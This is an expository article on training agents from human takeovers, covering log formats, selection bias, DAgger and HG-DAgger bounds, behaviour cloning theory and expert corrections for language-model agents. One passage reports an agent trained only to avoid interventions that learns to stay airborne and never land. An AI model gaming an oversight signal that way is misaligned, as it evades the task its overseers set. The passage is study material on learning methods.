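# Selection bias and distribution shift in training data from human takeovers

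## Supervised training and the data it records

Learning from interventions is a way of training a robot, vehicle or other agent while a human overseer watches and can take control at any moment. A takeover is an interval in which the overseer chooses the actions, and an uninterrupted step is one at which the agent acts and the overseer does not step in. Supervision keeps an unreliable agent from doing damage during training and produces corrections from which the agent can learn. The statistical problem is that overseers step in when something looks wrong, so the corrections cluster around near-failures, and their number and placement depend on who was watching and what that person could see. These choices affect anything trained on the record, whether a way of acting or an estimate of how well things are going.

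### A takeover and its log

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive along a hallway and round a sharp corner. The car used a laser range sensor to locate itself on a map the team had prepared. At every step, its controller chose one of 64 short manoeuvres and carried out only its first command before choosing again. A person watched and gave no input as long as the driving was acceptable. When the car swerved towards a wall, the person took over, steered it back to safety and returned control.

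A simplified log of such an episode, with invented numbers and the wall on the right, could look like this:

| Step | Distance to wall | Agent's action | Human's action | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cm | straight on | none | agent |
| 2 | 60 cm | slightly right | none | agent |
| 3 | 30 cm | slightly right | hard left | human |
| 4 | 45 cm | straight on | left | human |
| 5 | 80 cm | straight on | none | agent |

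At steps 3 and 4 the log contains both the agent's action and the human's, but the car carried out only the human's. The log therefore doesn't show what the agent's action at step 3 would have led to, and the only way to find out would have been to let the car continue towards the wall. At step 2 the car was already drifting, but the overseer had not yet reacted, so that row has the same form as the harmless one above it.

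Research teams keep different parts of this record. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, worked with a full-size car driving among simulated obstacles. The expert took control by turning a steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button, and the team added to its training set only what happened in between. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, whose tasks included simulated driving, kept the uninterrupted steps as well. So do two methods for training robots, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) and *OHP-RL* (2026). The main fields in each case are these:

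| Work | Uninterrupted step | Takeover step |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | nothing | observation, human action |
| Peng and colleagues | state, agent action, next state | state, agent's proposed action, human action, next state |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | state, executed action, flag for who acted, reward, success flag, next state | the same fields |
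| *OHP-RL* | state, agent action, reward, next state | state, human action, agent's rejected action, reward, next state |

The format of the log limits what analysts can learn from it later. If it stores only takeovers, they cannot compute how often the overseer left the agent in charge. If it omits the agent's proposed actions, they cannot tell which action the overseer objected to. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, therefore recommend separating the autonomous stretch, the takeover and the resumed stretch, and storing the trigger, the agent's and operator's actions, and the outcome. They also recommend recording the operator's purpose, because an operator who only stops a cup from falling demonstrates something different from one who goes on to finish washing it.

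Even the recorded human actions can be approximations of what the person did. The driver of the small car steered freely, and Spencer and colleagues converted each stretch of steering into the most similar of the 64 manoeuvres.

Takeovers may make up only a modest share of the log. The small car needed 1,120 steps to learn a collision-free right turn, 311 of them under human control. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 steps from eight people supervising a simulated robot, with humans in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

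### States, policies and values

The fields in these logs come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The state describes the situation at one step in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what comes next. For the small car, the state is its position, heading and speed. An agent often receives only part of the state, called its observation. A policy is the rule an agent or a person uses to choose actions based on observations, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. The simplest way to obtain a policy from human data is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a function that predicts the expert's recorded action from the recorded observation.

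The reward is the score for a single step, for example 1 for clearing the corner and 0 otherwise. Since an action can pay off much later, the quantity of interest is the sum of future rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the more distant ones. The value of a state is the expected sum from that state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value also fixes the first action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

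The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected discounted reward when the agent starts in s, takes a, and then follows the given policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. When the car is thirty centimetres from the wall, steering hard left might have a Q-value near 0.35, and driving straight on might have one near zero. Both values depend on who drives afterwards, because driving straight on leads to a different outcome if an overseer will soon rescue the car.

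The critic is the part of a learning system that estimates these quantities, and it usually trains on past steps stored in a replay buffer. Some methods for takeover data use no reward. Peng and colleagues build their Q-values from the interventions themselves, and in *Expert Intervention Learning*, Q is a cost, so lower is better.

### Executed control as a mixture

Neither the agent's policy nor the human's produced the log by itself. A gate, the rule that decides who controls each step, switched between them. Let π be the agent's policy, h the human's, and g(s) the probability that the human is in control in state s. The policy that generated the data, the behaviour policy b, is then

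b(a | s) = g(s) · h(a | s) + [1 − g(s)] · π(a | s).

Suppose that, 30 cm from the wall, the human has control 90% of the time and always steers left. When the agent has control, it steers left 20% of the time and otherwise drives straight. The car then steers left in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% of cases. Someone who looked only at the executed actions would think the agent was much better at avoiding the wall than it is.

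Published versions of the formula differ mainly in what the gate can respond to. For Kelly and colleagues it is a yes-or-no rule: the expert drives whenever the state lies outside a region that the expert considers safe. Teegavarapu and colleagues let g be a probability that depends on a recent stretch of states and actions. In the version of Peng and colleagues the human reacts to the state and to the action that the agent is about to take. With a gate of this last kind, g(s, a), the mixture becomes

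b(a | s) = [1 − g(s, a)] · π(a | s) + G(s) · h(a | s),

where G(s) is the average of g over the agent's proposals in state s, or in other words the overall chance of a takeover there.

The difference matters even when the car behaves the same. Suppose an overseer never interrupts a left turn but stops 90% of attempts to drive straight on. The car again steers left in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92% of cases. Under the first gate, which depended only on the distance to the wall, the agent steers left in 20% of the uninterrupted steps, which is its true rate. Under this second gate, the uninterrupted steps are the 20% of all steps in which the agent proposed left and the 8% in which it proposed driving straight on and was not stopped, so it appears to steer left 71% of the time.

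A gate can be random. DAgger, the earlier algorithm on which HG-DAgger builds, uses a weighted coin toss at each step to choose whose action the system carries out. Unlike a human's decision to take over, the toss does not depend on the road, so the steps it assigns to the human are a fair sample of the states the car passes through.

The same mixture appears in work on whether agents learn to resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, define an interruption operator of this form, but their weight is a design parameter, the probability that the agent yields once someone has pressed the button. In takeover data, the overseer determines the weight, and researchers have to model or estimate it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call the agent's own choices the virtual policy and the executed ones the empirical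 policy.

The formula does not account for an agent's memory, which keeps updating during a takeover on observations that result from someone else's steering. In simulated drone flights, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, found a higher risk of collision after the agent got control back. Redesigning the memory to take account of interruptions cut those collisions by 74% in the best case. For agents with memory, the steps just after a takeover therefore differ from other uninterrupted steps, which is a practical reason to mark them in the log.

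### Covariate shift, selection bias and confounding

Three separate problems can make a policy trained on this data fail, and they call for different remedies.

Covariate shift is a difference between the states seen in training and the states the trained policy visits. Once a car trained on a careful driver's recordings makes its first mistake, it ends up in positions the recordings don't include. The problem also arises with ordinary demonstrations, which involve no gate, and small errors can then compound over a long drive.

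Selection bias arises when what gets recorded depends on the thing being measured. In a log of takeovers alone, the car is close to a wall at almost every step, although it spent most of the day in the middle of the track. Statisticians represent selection with an indicator S that equals 1 for the cases that enter the sample. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) notes that analysts only ever see cases with S = 1, so every estimate is conditional on selection whether they intend it or not. Suppose selection depends only on some recorded feature, such as distance to the wall. Analysing each distance separately then helps only partly, because estimating how the car does overall also requires knowing how often it is at each distance, and the selected sample misrepresents those frequencies. Discarding the takeovers does not avoid bias either, as Orseau and Armstrong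 warn that deleting interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

Confounding occurs when a hidden factor influences both the overseer's actions and the outcome. The car in the *HG-DAgger* experiment received the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane, so if the expert swerved because of a second obstacle further on, the log would contain a swerve with no visible cause. Kelly and colleagues include this asymmetry in their notation, in which the human acts on the full state and the agent acts on an observation of it. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish factors that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. The second obstacle would be a factor that only the expert sees, while an unnoticed gust of wind that pushes the car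 sideways and upsets the expert's steering would be noise.

Researchers do confuse these problems. In a well-known self-driving failure, a car brakes once and then keeps braking, because the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly in the training data. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues attributed such failures to the learner mistaking what causes the expert's actions, and described the previous state and action as a confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues replied in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that nothing in those experiments was hidden, because the previous action is in the data. They attributed the failure to covariate shift, made worse by limited data or a model too simple to represent the expert. Their argument suggests checking whether the log contains every relevant variable. If it does, and it covers all the situations that matter, behaviour cloning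 recovers the expert's policy given enough data and a flexible enough model. If a relevant variable is missing, the error can remain however much data there is.

### A road with two zones

A small invented example illustrates these distortions with numbers. A car drives 1,000 steps under its own policy while an overseer watches. At each step it is either in the middle of the road or near the edge, and its chosen action is either correct or an error.

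| Zone | Steps | Agent errs on | Overseer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-road | 900 | 2% of steps | 10% of errors |
| Near the edge | 100 | 40% of steps | 90% of errors |

The overseer never interrupts a correct action. In the notation above, g is 0.1 for an error in mid-road, 0.9 for an error near the edge, and 0 otherwise. Each takeover counts as one step. The overseer reacts only to the zone and the agent's action, and the log records the zone, so the example as it stands contains selection but no confounding.

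## Why small errors compound and why humans are given control of the takeover

In the two-zone example, the car makes 58 errors over 1,000 steps, 18 in mid-road and 40 near the edge. Testing it only in mid-road, where a careful driver spends nearly all the time, would have given an error rate of 2% and an expected total of 20 errors. Behaviour cloning leads to the same underestimate because its training and test data both come from places the expert goes. Researchers first turned to interactive training because theory showed how large the gap between expected and actual errors can become.

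### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of ignoring the gap can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the states that the expert visits, a cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability e. The clone then drives alone, and its extra cost builds up as follows:

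1. Until its first mistake, the clone is in exactly the states the expert would have reached. Its chance of making that first mistake at any particular step is therefore at most e.
2. After the mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where the training data offers no guidance. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, so a first mistake at step t costs up to T − t + 1.
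3. Adding this up over all steps gives e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2.

The published bound, T²e, is about twice as large because it also covers clones whose mistakes are concentrated at the start, where they do the most damage.

With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the clone would lose 1 step on average if each mistake affected only the step where it happened. The sum in step 3 gives a loss of 50.5 steps, and the published bound gives 100, which is every step in the task. An exact calculation, with a constant 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and no recovery afterwards, gives about 37. About 63% of runs contain a mistake, and the early ones ruin most of the run. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. With e = 0.001, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the average loss from 4.9 to 18.8 steps, almost fourfold.

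The loss can be large even when mistakes sometimes cancel out. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses its own last output as input. The expected number of wrong outputs is

T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)] / (4e),

which comes to about 29 for the same T and e. The formula fits a process in which one slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip happens to put them right.

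In one experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planner. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of Mario pressed against one. The program sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there.

### DAgger and the linear bound

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert labels the states that the learner reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake:

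1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. In round i, let the weighted coin toss decide who acts at each step, with probability βᵢ for the expert.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in every state visited, whoever was in control, and add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Retrain on the whole dataset and repeat. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

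The mixing weight β starts at 1 and must shrink so that its average over the rounds tends to zero. The simplest version sets β to zero after the first round, so the learner does all the driving from then on.

Two results make up the guarantee. The first concerns any policy that disagrees with the expert on a fraction e of the states it visits itself. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by expert driving to the end of the task, never adds more than u to the total cost. Then

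J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTe,

where J is the expected total cost. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the task. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and these chances add up to Te.

The number u measures how hard it is to recover from an error. If an expert needs five costly steps to bring a swerving car back to the middle of the road, u is 5, and the extra cost for T = 100 and e = 0.01 is at most 5. If the road runs along a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the whole run, so u is about 100 and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one. In effect, u measures the extra cost when an expert takes over immediately after an error, so DAgger has the better bound in just those tasks where a rescue would work.

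The second result shows that DAgger finds a policy with low error on the states that policy visits. This is harder than ordinary supervised learning because the states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a repeated game. In each round, the algorithm commits to a policy and then incurs a loss, which measures how much the policy disagrees with the expert on the states collected in that round. Retraining on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over the past rounds. If the loss function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), this strategy has "no regret", meaning its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight.

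If the learner did the driving, each policy's loss in its own round is its error on the states it reaches. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so its extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds required is roughly proportional to uT. If no policy the learner can represent imitates the expert well, ε is large and the guarantee is of little use. Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so for them the argument motivates the method but doesn't prove the bound.

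In one of the experiments, a human expert steered a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of expert driving did not make the cloned policy fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each.

### Labelling without control

The states collected in a round resemble the learner's own only if the expert seldom acts. The proof's bound on the mismatch, 2Tβ, is informative only when β is below 1/T, so in a 100-step task the expert must be in control less than 1% of the time. These conditions are awkward for people, but a planning program can supply labels under them as easily as under any others.

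A person in a car cannot. Kelly and colleagues give several reasons, drawing on research on pilots and remote operators:

- People steer by watching how the vehicle responds. When β is zero, the vehicle never carries out their commands, so they get no feedback at all. Labelling a recording afterwards has the same drawback.
- When control switches back and forth at random, the vehicle follows some commands and ignores others. To the driver this feels like a delay in the steering, and people are sensitive even to small delays. They may change how they drive to compensate, and the learner then copies the changed behaviour.
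- People who sense that they have lost some of their control tend to correct too strongly. Pilots can set an aircraft oscillating in this way, and switching between two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable alone.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a paper on robot training, likewise attributes the difficulty of giving corrections under constant switching to oscillations in the system. A larger β would give the driver more authority and make training safer, but at β = 1 DAgger becomes behaviour cloning again. Kelly and colleagues doubted that there is always a satisfactory value in between.

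### HG-DAgger and the guarantee it gives up

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the expert decide when to take and return control, instead of switching at random, so the expert has uninterrupted control during each takeover. The learner is first trained to imitate the original demonstrations, and after each round it retrains on those demonstrations and all the takeovers so far.

In the driving experiments, all methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and went through five further rounds, normally of 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or continued cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the human's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspected perceived lag but did not test for it. On the real car, with five layouts of simulated obstacles, the counts were small:

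| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues regarded these road results as a reason for further testing, not as statistical proof. The comparison is also narrower than it looks, because it did not test how people label when they have no control at all. Their version of DAgger started with β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so the human still had control 44% of the time in the fifth round, and control constantly switched between the human and the learned policy.

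The human gate gives up the coverage on which DAgger's guarantee depends. The linear bound needs the learner's error averaged over all the states it visits, and DAgger estimates that average because the expert labels every one of them. HG-DAgger collects labels only where the expert has chosen to drive. Suppose those situations make up 10% of what the learner encounters, and it disagrees with the expert in 1% of them. Its overall error is then

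0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × (its error everywhere else),

and the takeovers provide no measurement of the second term. If the error elsewhere is 5%, the overall error is 4.6%, and the bound on the extra cost is 4.6 times what the takeover data would suggest. During a takeover, moreover, the expert's steering determines which states come next, so even the labelled states are not quite the ones the learner would have reached alone.

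Kelly and colleagues supported the method with experiments but offered no replacement for the theorem. The original demonstrations fill part of the gap, and an expert who leaves the agent in charge presumably sees no danger, but neither the demonstrations nor the expert's inaction amounts to a label. The method also requires someone who can recognise danger and react in time, so Kelly and colleagues considered it unsuitable for tasks too fast for people.

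### Letting the robot decide

The robot can also decide when to ask for help. Kelly and colleagues took a step toward this by training several neural networks as the learner and measuring how much their outputs disagreed, which they called doubt. They set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the doubt values recorded at takeovers. A simulated car collided about 12 times as often, and left the road about 20 times as often, when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching to later work.

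ThriftyDAgger does use such a gate during training. According to Gao and colleagues, the robot asks for help when a state is novel or risky. It detects novelty through disagreement among several networks, and it treats a state as risky when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. Thresholds on both quantities set how often it asks. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaced thresholds that need tuning for each environment with stochastic reach-tubes, a tool for verifying dynamical systems, and reduced the number of expert interventions.

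An automatic gate makes the data easier to analyse because its rule is known. Analysts can recompute from the log why it triggered a request for help in one state and not in another, whereas they have to infer a person's reasons. But the gate is only as good as the robot's estimates. If the robot is wrong but its estimated confidence is high, the gate won't trigger a request, even though a person watching might notice the error.

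### Whether interaction is needed

Later work has questioned how often the quadratic cost arises in practice. In the 2021 paper on feedback discussed earlier, Spencer and colleagues divided imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data:

| Regime | Learner can represent the expert's policy | Expert's data covers the learner's states | Extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | error can fall to zero |
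| "Goldilocks" | no | yes, within a factor C | at most the smaller of TCue and T²e |
| Hard | no | no | of order T²e in the worst case |

The learner visits any state at most C times as often as the expert does. With C = 10 and u = 1, the bound for the example with T = 100 and e = 0.01 is 10, compared with 1 for the interactive bound and 100 in the worst case. Spencer and colleagues argued that a simulator and the original recordings are enough to remove the factor C in this middle regime, without further help from the expert. Interaction with the expert is indispensable only in the hard regime.

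They also concluded that common benchmarks are too simple to show the compounding errors that engineers encounter on real robots. With 25 expert recordings, plain cloning scored 5,349 on a simulated walking task where the expert scored 5,496, and it came within the expert's margin of error on nearly all the other tasks.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and showed that the horizon penalty can disappear even with limited data. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the expected loss of reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

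8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. If the total reward can grow with the number of steps, R grows too, and the loss is linear in T, not quadratic.

The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. The learner's run is identical to the expert's until the learner first departs from what the expert would do. The chance of a departure at some point is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is driving, so there is no penalty for switching drivers. This is consistent with the older bound. With a per-step error of 1% over 100 steps, 63% of runs contain a mistake. If training instead brings the share of runs with a mistake down to 1%, the per-step error is about 0.01%, and T²e is only 1. The older analysis held the per-step error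 fixed as tasks got longer, while the newer one shows that long demonstrations can lower it.

The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method improves on cloning in this setting. Their experiments on simulated walking and an Atari game agreed with the theory, but the learner had the same network architecture as the expert. When no policy available to the learner matches the expert's, one version of their bound again contains a term that grows with the length of the task. A network that imitates a human driver using input from a few sensors may well be in that position, partly because the human sees things that the sensors do not detect.

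Work from 2026 has concentrated on such mismatches. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners that cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent its Q-values. They proved that such a learner can match the expert's performance efficiently if it can query the expert in the states it reaches, and that recordings alone are not enough in general. In their simulations, a method based on this result outperformed both cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers experts who make random errors. With such experts, the data needed to learn from recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while the data needed for interactive learning grows at most polynomially. Human overseers are noisy too, though not necessarily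 in the way the theory assumes.

Steering adds a further difficulty because it is continuous. The bounds so far depend on how often the learner picks exactly the expert's action, and a learned steering angle is almost never exactly right. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) therefore measured the distance between the learner's actions and the expert's. They constructed tasks in which the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances die out quickly, but the error of any smooth, simple learner still grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. Growth at that rate multiplies the error by about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

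The construction is like a pair of cars that respond differently to the steering wheel. Each car has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would make the other car swerve, and the recordings are not enough to determine which car the learner has. Doing nothing would keep either car steady, but it would not imitate the expert.

Simchowitz and colleagues identified several ways to keep errors from compounding exponentially. A learner can commit to several actions at a time or use a policy whose randomness varies strongly with the state, as diffusion policies in robotics do. Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case. These results describe worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no horizon penalty on a walking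 task that also has continuous actions. Still, the results are a reason to collect recoveries from off the usual path, which takeovers supply. Task length alone is a weaker argument for interaction than it seemed in 2011.

### Takeovers in language-model agents

Language-model agents work through long tasks by running commands and reading the results, and each early mistake stays in the text they use to make later decisions. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) applied mid-task takeovers to agents that fix software bugs. A student model with 32 billion parameters began each task, and a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over at a turn drawn at random from the first 30 and finished it. They kept only the runs whose final code passed all the tests, removed runs with repetitive loops, and trained the student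 only on the stronger model's part.

They measured the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training data added | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| none | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |

The mixture of takeovers and demonstrations scored 39.0%, compared with 36.0% for a larger number of demonstrations alone, although the difference is only 15 issues. Also training on the student's own part of each run reduced the result from 40.0% to 31.8%, removing nearly all the benefit. Later takeovers seemed slightly more useful. In a smaller comparison with equal amounts of data, switching within turns 0 to 6 gave 31%, and switching within turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%.

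Lauffer and colleagues note that their method also lacks DAgger's guarantee. Its gate is simpler than a human one because the switching turn is drawn without regard to how well the student is doing. Selection happened afterwards, when the team discarded runs that the student finished before the switch and runs that the expert failed to rescue.

Using a model as the expert also removes the difficulties humans have with labelling. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) returned to DAgger's original design, choosing the student or the teacher at random to act at each turn. The teacher labelled every state visited, including those on the student's turns, which a human driver can't reliably do. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, resolved 27.3% of the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues the researchers could run, compared with 22.9% after training on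 the teacher's demonstrations. A variant in which the teacher took over once and finished the task reached 24.5%.

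## What data collected only at takeovers contains and leaves out

The two-zone example shows what a takeover-only method such as HG-DAgger collects. Multiplying the steps by the error rate, and the errors by the share that the overseer stops, gives these averages over 1,000 steps:

| | Mid-road | Near the edge | Share near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps driven | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Errors | 18 | 40 | 69% |
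| Takeovers | 1.8 | 36 | 95% |
| Errors that nobody stopped | 16.2 | 4 | 20% |

The log contains about 38 takeovers. Of these, 95% happen near the edge, where the agent spends 10% of its time and makes 69% of its errors. The rise from 10% to 69% occurs because the agent errs more often near the edge, and it would appear even if the overseer caught every error. The further rise to 95% occurs because the overseer stops nine in ten errors near the edge but only one in ten in mid-road. A takeover is 180 times as likely at a step near the edge (36%) as at a step in mid-road (0.2%).

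A learner gets 36 corrections from this sample for driving near the edge of the road and about two for driving mid-road. Roughly one log in six has no mid-road data. The sample also leaves out the 942 steps where the agent was already right and the 20 errors, mostly mid-road, that nobody stopped.

How much this matters depends on the learner. A lookup table with a separate entry for each zone needs only one mid-road example to store the correct action there. If a learner uses the same parameters in both zones, its output is a compromise between them. Suppose the edge is on the right, the correct steering is 0° in mid-road and 20° to the left near the edge, and the policy can learn only one angle for both. Minimising the squared error on the takeovers gives 19°, so the car would pull hard to the left in mid-road. A fair sample of the driving would give 2°. A neural network falls between these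 extremes, because it can tell the zones apart but shares most of its parameters between them.

### Perfect recoveries that avoid nothing

Even a lookup table fails if the decisive mistake came before the takeover. In an appendix to *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), Spencer and colleagues construct a small example in which the learner has a choice between left and right at only two points. Going left at the start leads to a state that the expert considers bad, where the expert always takes over and goes left. Going right at the start avoids that state. They score the four possible policies by how often they are in bad territory and by how often they disagree with the expert's recoveries:

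| Choice at the start | Choice in the bad state | Penalty for bad states | Disagreement with recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 0 |
| left | right | 2 | 1 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the top row imitates every recovery perfectly, but it enters the bad state and needs the expert on every run. Training on takeovers alone minimises only the last column, so it does not train the learner to go right at the start. The policy in the bottom row chooses wrongly in the bad state, but it also scores zero in that column because it never reaches that state. Takeovers stored from earlier runs would rule out this policy. However, neither stored nor additional takeovers would distinguish the policy in the top row from the one that goes right and then left, because no takeover ever happens at the start.

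Spencer and colleagues also proved more generally that enough rounds of takeover-only training produce a policy that imitates the expert's recoveries nearly as well as the best available policy, measured in the states where the learner's own takeovers occur. The policy can still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

The counterexample leaves out the original demonstrations, which HG-DAgger keeps. One full demonstration by an expert who goes right would show the learner which way to go at the start. But in a longer task, many decisions can lead to trouble several steps later, and a limited set of demonstrations will cover only some of them.

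An agent trained only to avoid takeovers can fail to learn the task itself. In a landing task described in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the overseer could stop the agent but did not show it what to do. With a method that only minimised interventions, the agent learned to stay off the ground and never landed. It did land with a method that also drew on an earlier policy for the task.

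### Jerky driving on a real car

Spencer and colleagues compared takeover-only training with EIL on their small car at the sharp right turn. EIL learns from the takeovers and also from the stretches in which the person did nothing. The sample counts below are what each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The last two columns describe the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps, with jerkiness measured by how quickly the steering angle changed:

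| Method | Expert samples | All samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Takeover-only training was the quickest way to get a car that did not crash, needing 88 fewer expert samples than EIL and half as many steps overall. But the trained car weaved along the corridor, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's and nearly twice as jerky as the human's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to an imbalanced dataset made up largely of abrupt recoveries. Smoothness alone is a poor measure of success, though, because the car trained by behavior cloning steered most smoothly of all but never learned to avoid collisions.

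The result fits the calculation with the single steering angle, although it comes from one car at one corner with one supervisor. Unlike HG-DAgger, EIL both treats the smooth stretches as acceptable and marks the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, so the comparison does not show which of these made the driving smoother.

### Mixing takeovers with demonstrations

One remedy is to mix the takeovers with ordinary demonstrations, but the proportions matter. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot on three tasks with soft objects: putting a marker into a pencil pouch and zipping it up, opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle, and packing three items into a drawstring snack bag. The starting policy for each task was trained on 200 demonstrations and succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of 50 trials,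 respectively.

In one of the methods that Fang and colleagues compared, training continued on batches that were half demonstrations and half takeovers. On the pencil pouch and the snack bag, the resulting policy did worse than the starting policy, which had received no new data. They explain that the 50/50 mix biased training towards the states in which people had intervened.

Their collection procedure makes this plausible. Each round had 100 episodes, and the operator rescued about half of those that were failing. A policy that fails on the pencil pouch 64% of the time would yield about 32 rescues in the first round. If half of each batch comes from those 32 rescues and half from 200 demonstrations, each rescue gets about six times the weight of a demonstration, even though it covers only part of the task. But the experiment tested only this ratio, and the 12% baseline for the snack bag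 is six successes, so the drop there is a few trials at most. The takeovers still had some use, since the team's own method combined them with the robot's successful runs and improved on the starting policy in all three tasks.

An even split can also work well. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, filled half of each batch with takeovers and half with steps outside them, including those the robot took itself. On two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a hole and loading a coffee machine, this did better than the other ways they tried of using intervention data. The robot's own steps kept the new policy close to the old one where the old one was already working. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so they do not show which half of the mix made the difference.

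### When the takeover begins and ends

What a takeover records also depends on when it starts. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an automatic gate that calls for help, after which the expert completes the task. If the expert takes over too early, much of the recording shows things the robot could already do. A late takeover is recorded only after the robot has gone wrong, so it misses part of the behaviour the robot needed to learn and may include time spent undoing the mistake.

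They tested the effect of timing alone in a simulated drawer task where the robot met an object at an unfamiliar angle. For each of six fixed takeover steps, they collected the same number of expert actions and trained a copy of the same policy with the same settings. Success rose from 42% when the expert took over immediately, which amounts to a full demonstration, to 78% when the expert took over at step 80. Later takeovers make each recording shorter, so the same number of expert actions yields more recordings of the difficult part.

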